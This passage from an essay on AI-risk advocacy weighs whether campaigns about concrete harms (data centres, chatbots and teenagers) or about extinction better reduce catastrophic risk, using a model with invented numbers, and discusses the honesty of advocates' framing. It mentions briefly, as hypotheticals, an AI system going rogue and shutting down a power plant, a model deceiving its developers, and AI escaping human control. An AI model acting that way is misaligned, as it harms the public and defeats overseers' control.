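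Reagan saw *The Day After* before the public did. He wrote that it made him want "to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, according to Mental Floss. Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, claims that the film "almost surely" helped hasten the end of the Cold War. But we can't test that claim by rerunning the 1980s without the film, and a president who already wanted both a strong deterrent and peace could have written the same words after a military briefing.

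If Lowry is right, Reagan may have mattered more than all the other viewers combined. Abramovitch and Chen suggest that an audience of only the US president might deserve a score of up to a billion, compared with 1 for an average person. At the upper limit, Reagan would count for ten times as much as 100 million average viewers. An advocate who accepts anything close to this should spend less on films and more on private briefings.

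Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After* worked, while extinction messages about AI don't, because people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may well have made the film easier to believe. But if the film changed few opinions, even showing most of the viewing public a danger they could picture wasn't enough to start a movement.

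### When popular anger produces the wrong law

A message can reach many people and persuade them to act, but still do little to reduce the risk of extinction if the law they ask for addresses something else. A simple way to account for this is to multiply the number of people a message reaches by the share who act on it and by the *fit* of their demand, which is 0 if the law they want would do nothing about catastrophic risk and 1 if it would do as much as the best available law. The numbers in the table are invented.

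| Subject of the message | People reached | Share who act | People who act | Fit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Children and chatbots | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 15,000 | 0.10 | 1,500 |
| Extinction | 200,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 |

The message about data centres gets 20 times as many people to act as the extinction message, but has only a quarter of its value. The message about children does best, but only if its fit is above about 0.05 (800 ÷ 15,000). A message test such as MaxDiff can help estimate the share who act, but it does not measure fit.

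Opponents of leading with concrete harms think the policies people want in response to those harms barely overlap with the policies that would reduce existential risk. Someone angry about her electricity bill wants the data centre to pay for its own power, and a law that makes it do so doesn't affect what the company trains there. A parent who has read about a chatbot and a suicide may want an age limit, which the company can comply with while continuing to build a system that nobody can control. Opponents might add that legislators who have just passed a law on AI will feel they have dealt with it.

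Trippenbach and colleagues reply that public anger creates "policy demand", which legislators can meet with laws broader than the original complaint. Concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into environmental policy. A suicide linked to a chatbot could similarly lead to compulsory tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A test for whether a chatbot encourages suicide won't show whether a model can deceive its developers. But once a regulator has the staff and the legal power to demand tests, adding another is much easier than creating the regulator.

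They admit that this may not happen and that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans. Suppose a campaign about children leads either to a broad law with a fit of 0.3 or to a narrow one with a fit of 0.01. By this calculation, it beats the extinction campaign if the chance of the broad law is above about 15 percent. If the narrow law does harm by using up legislators' interest, and so has a fit of −0.05, the chance must be above about 30 percent. Nobody has good estimates of these chances, and people who study legislatures may be better able to make them than people who test messages.

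The objection is strongest for data centres. Local opposition could still slow the development of dangerous systems if companies had nowhere else to build. In the table, a fit above 0.04 would beat the extinction message. But a company that can't build in one county will usually try the next one, or another country.

Advocates can improve the fit by choosing what they ask for, since a bill can cover more than the subject of its advertisement. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. Seventy percent of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent wanted them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent wanted them for bad study help.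 A bill on children could apparently include penalties for incidents like the power plant shutdown without losing many supporters.

Penalties are weak protection against extinction because nobody could collect them afterwards, but they could still make companies more careful about the smaller accidents that might come first. Toscano and Stone also found in a randomised test that voters of both parties preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The test didn't include a candidate who wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

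Campaigns about present harms might also make the risk of extinction harder to explain later. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) found that its two most effective definitions of AI helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them think less about AI as sentient or conscious. An AI system doesn't need to be conscious to escape human control, but some listeners may conclude that a pattern detector can't be dangerous. Somewhat reassuringly, Hou and colleagues found in their main experiment, with 718 participants, that describing AI in human or non-human terms made little or no difference to people's views, including those on loss of control.

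The calculation counts 20,000 letters as 20 times as useful as 1,000, although extra letters may stop influencing a legislator long before that, and it ignores opponents who organise in response. To replace some of the invented numbers with real ones, a campaign could send a random half of its mailing list a message about children and the other half one about extinction, then record how many people write to their representatives and which laws they ask for.

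### Is it honest to lead with something else?

Advocates have to consider separately whether a campaign is effective and whether it is honest, because it can be either without the other. For example, an advocate who thinks extinction is by far the greatest danger from AI might campaign for a bill about chatbots and teenagers. If she believes that chatbots harm teenagers and that the bill would protect them, her advertisements can be completely true. She doesn't have to rank all her worries each time she speaks.

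An advocate would mislead people if she told a parents' group that child safety was her only reason for supporting a bill when she had another, or if she promoted a child safety law that she thought useless for children because it might help with something else. She could check by imagining the parents reading her private strategy memo. Few of them would mind reading "we care about both, and this bill helps with both", but they would rightly feel used if they read "parents are the easiest people to frighten".

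Advocates who use a scandal to introduce a safety point shouldn't pretend to be shocked by it, and those who talk directly about extinction shouldn't overstate the risk. For example, someone who privately puts the risk at 10 percent shouldn't tell an audience that everyone will certainly die, even if the stronger claim gets more attention.

Hiding a motive can also be a practical mistake. David Sacks and others have already accused people who warn about AI of running a coordinated operation, and a leaked memo would seem to prove them right. But the risk of a leak is only a reason to avoid getting caught, and Maria would have misled the parents even if the memo never leaked.
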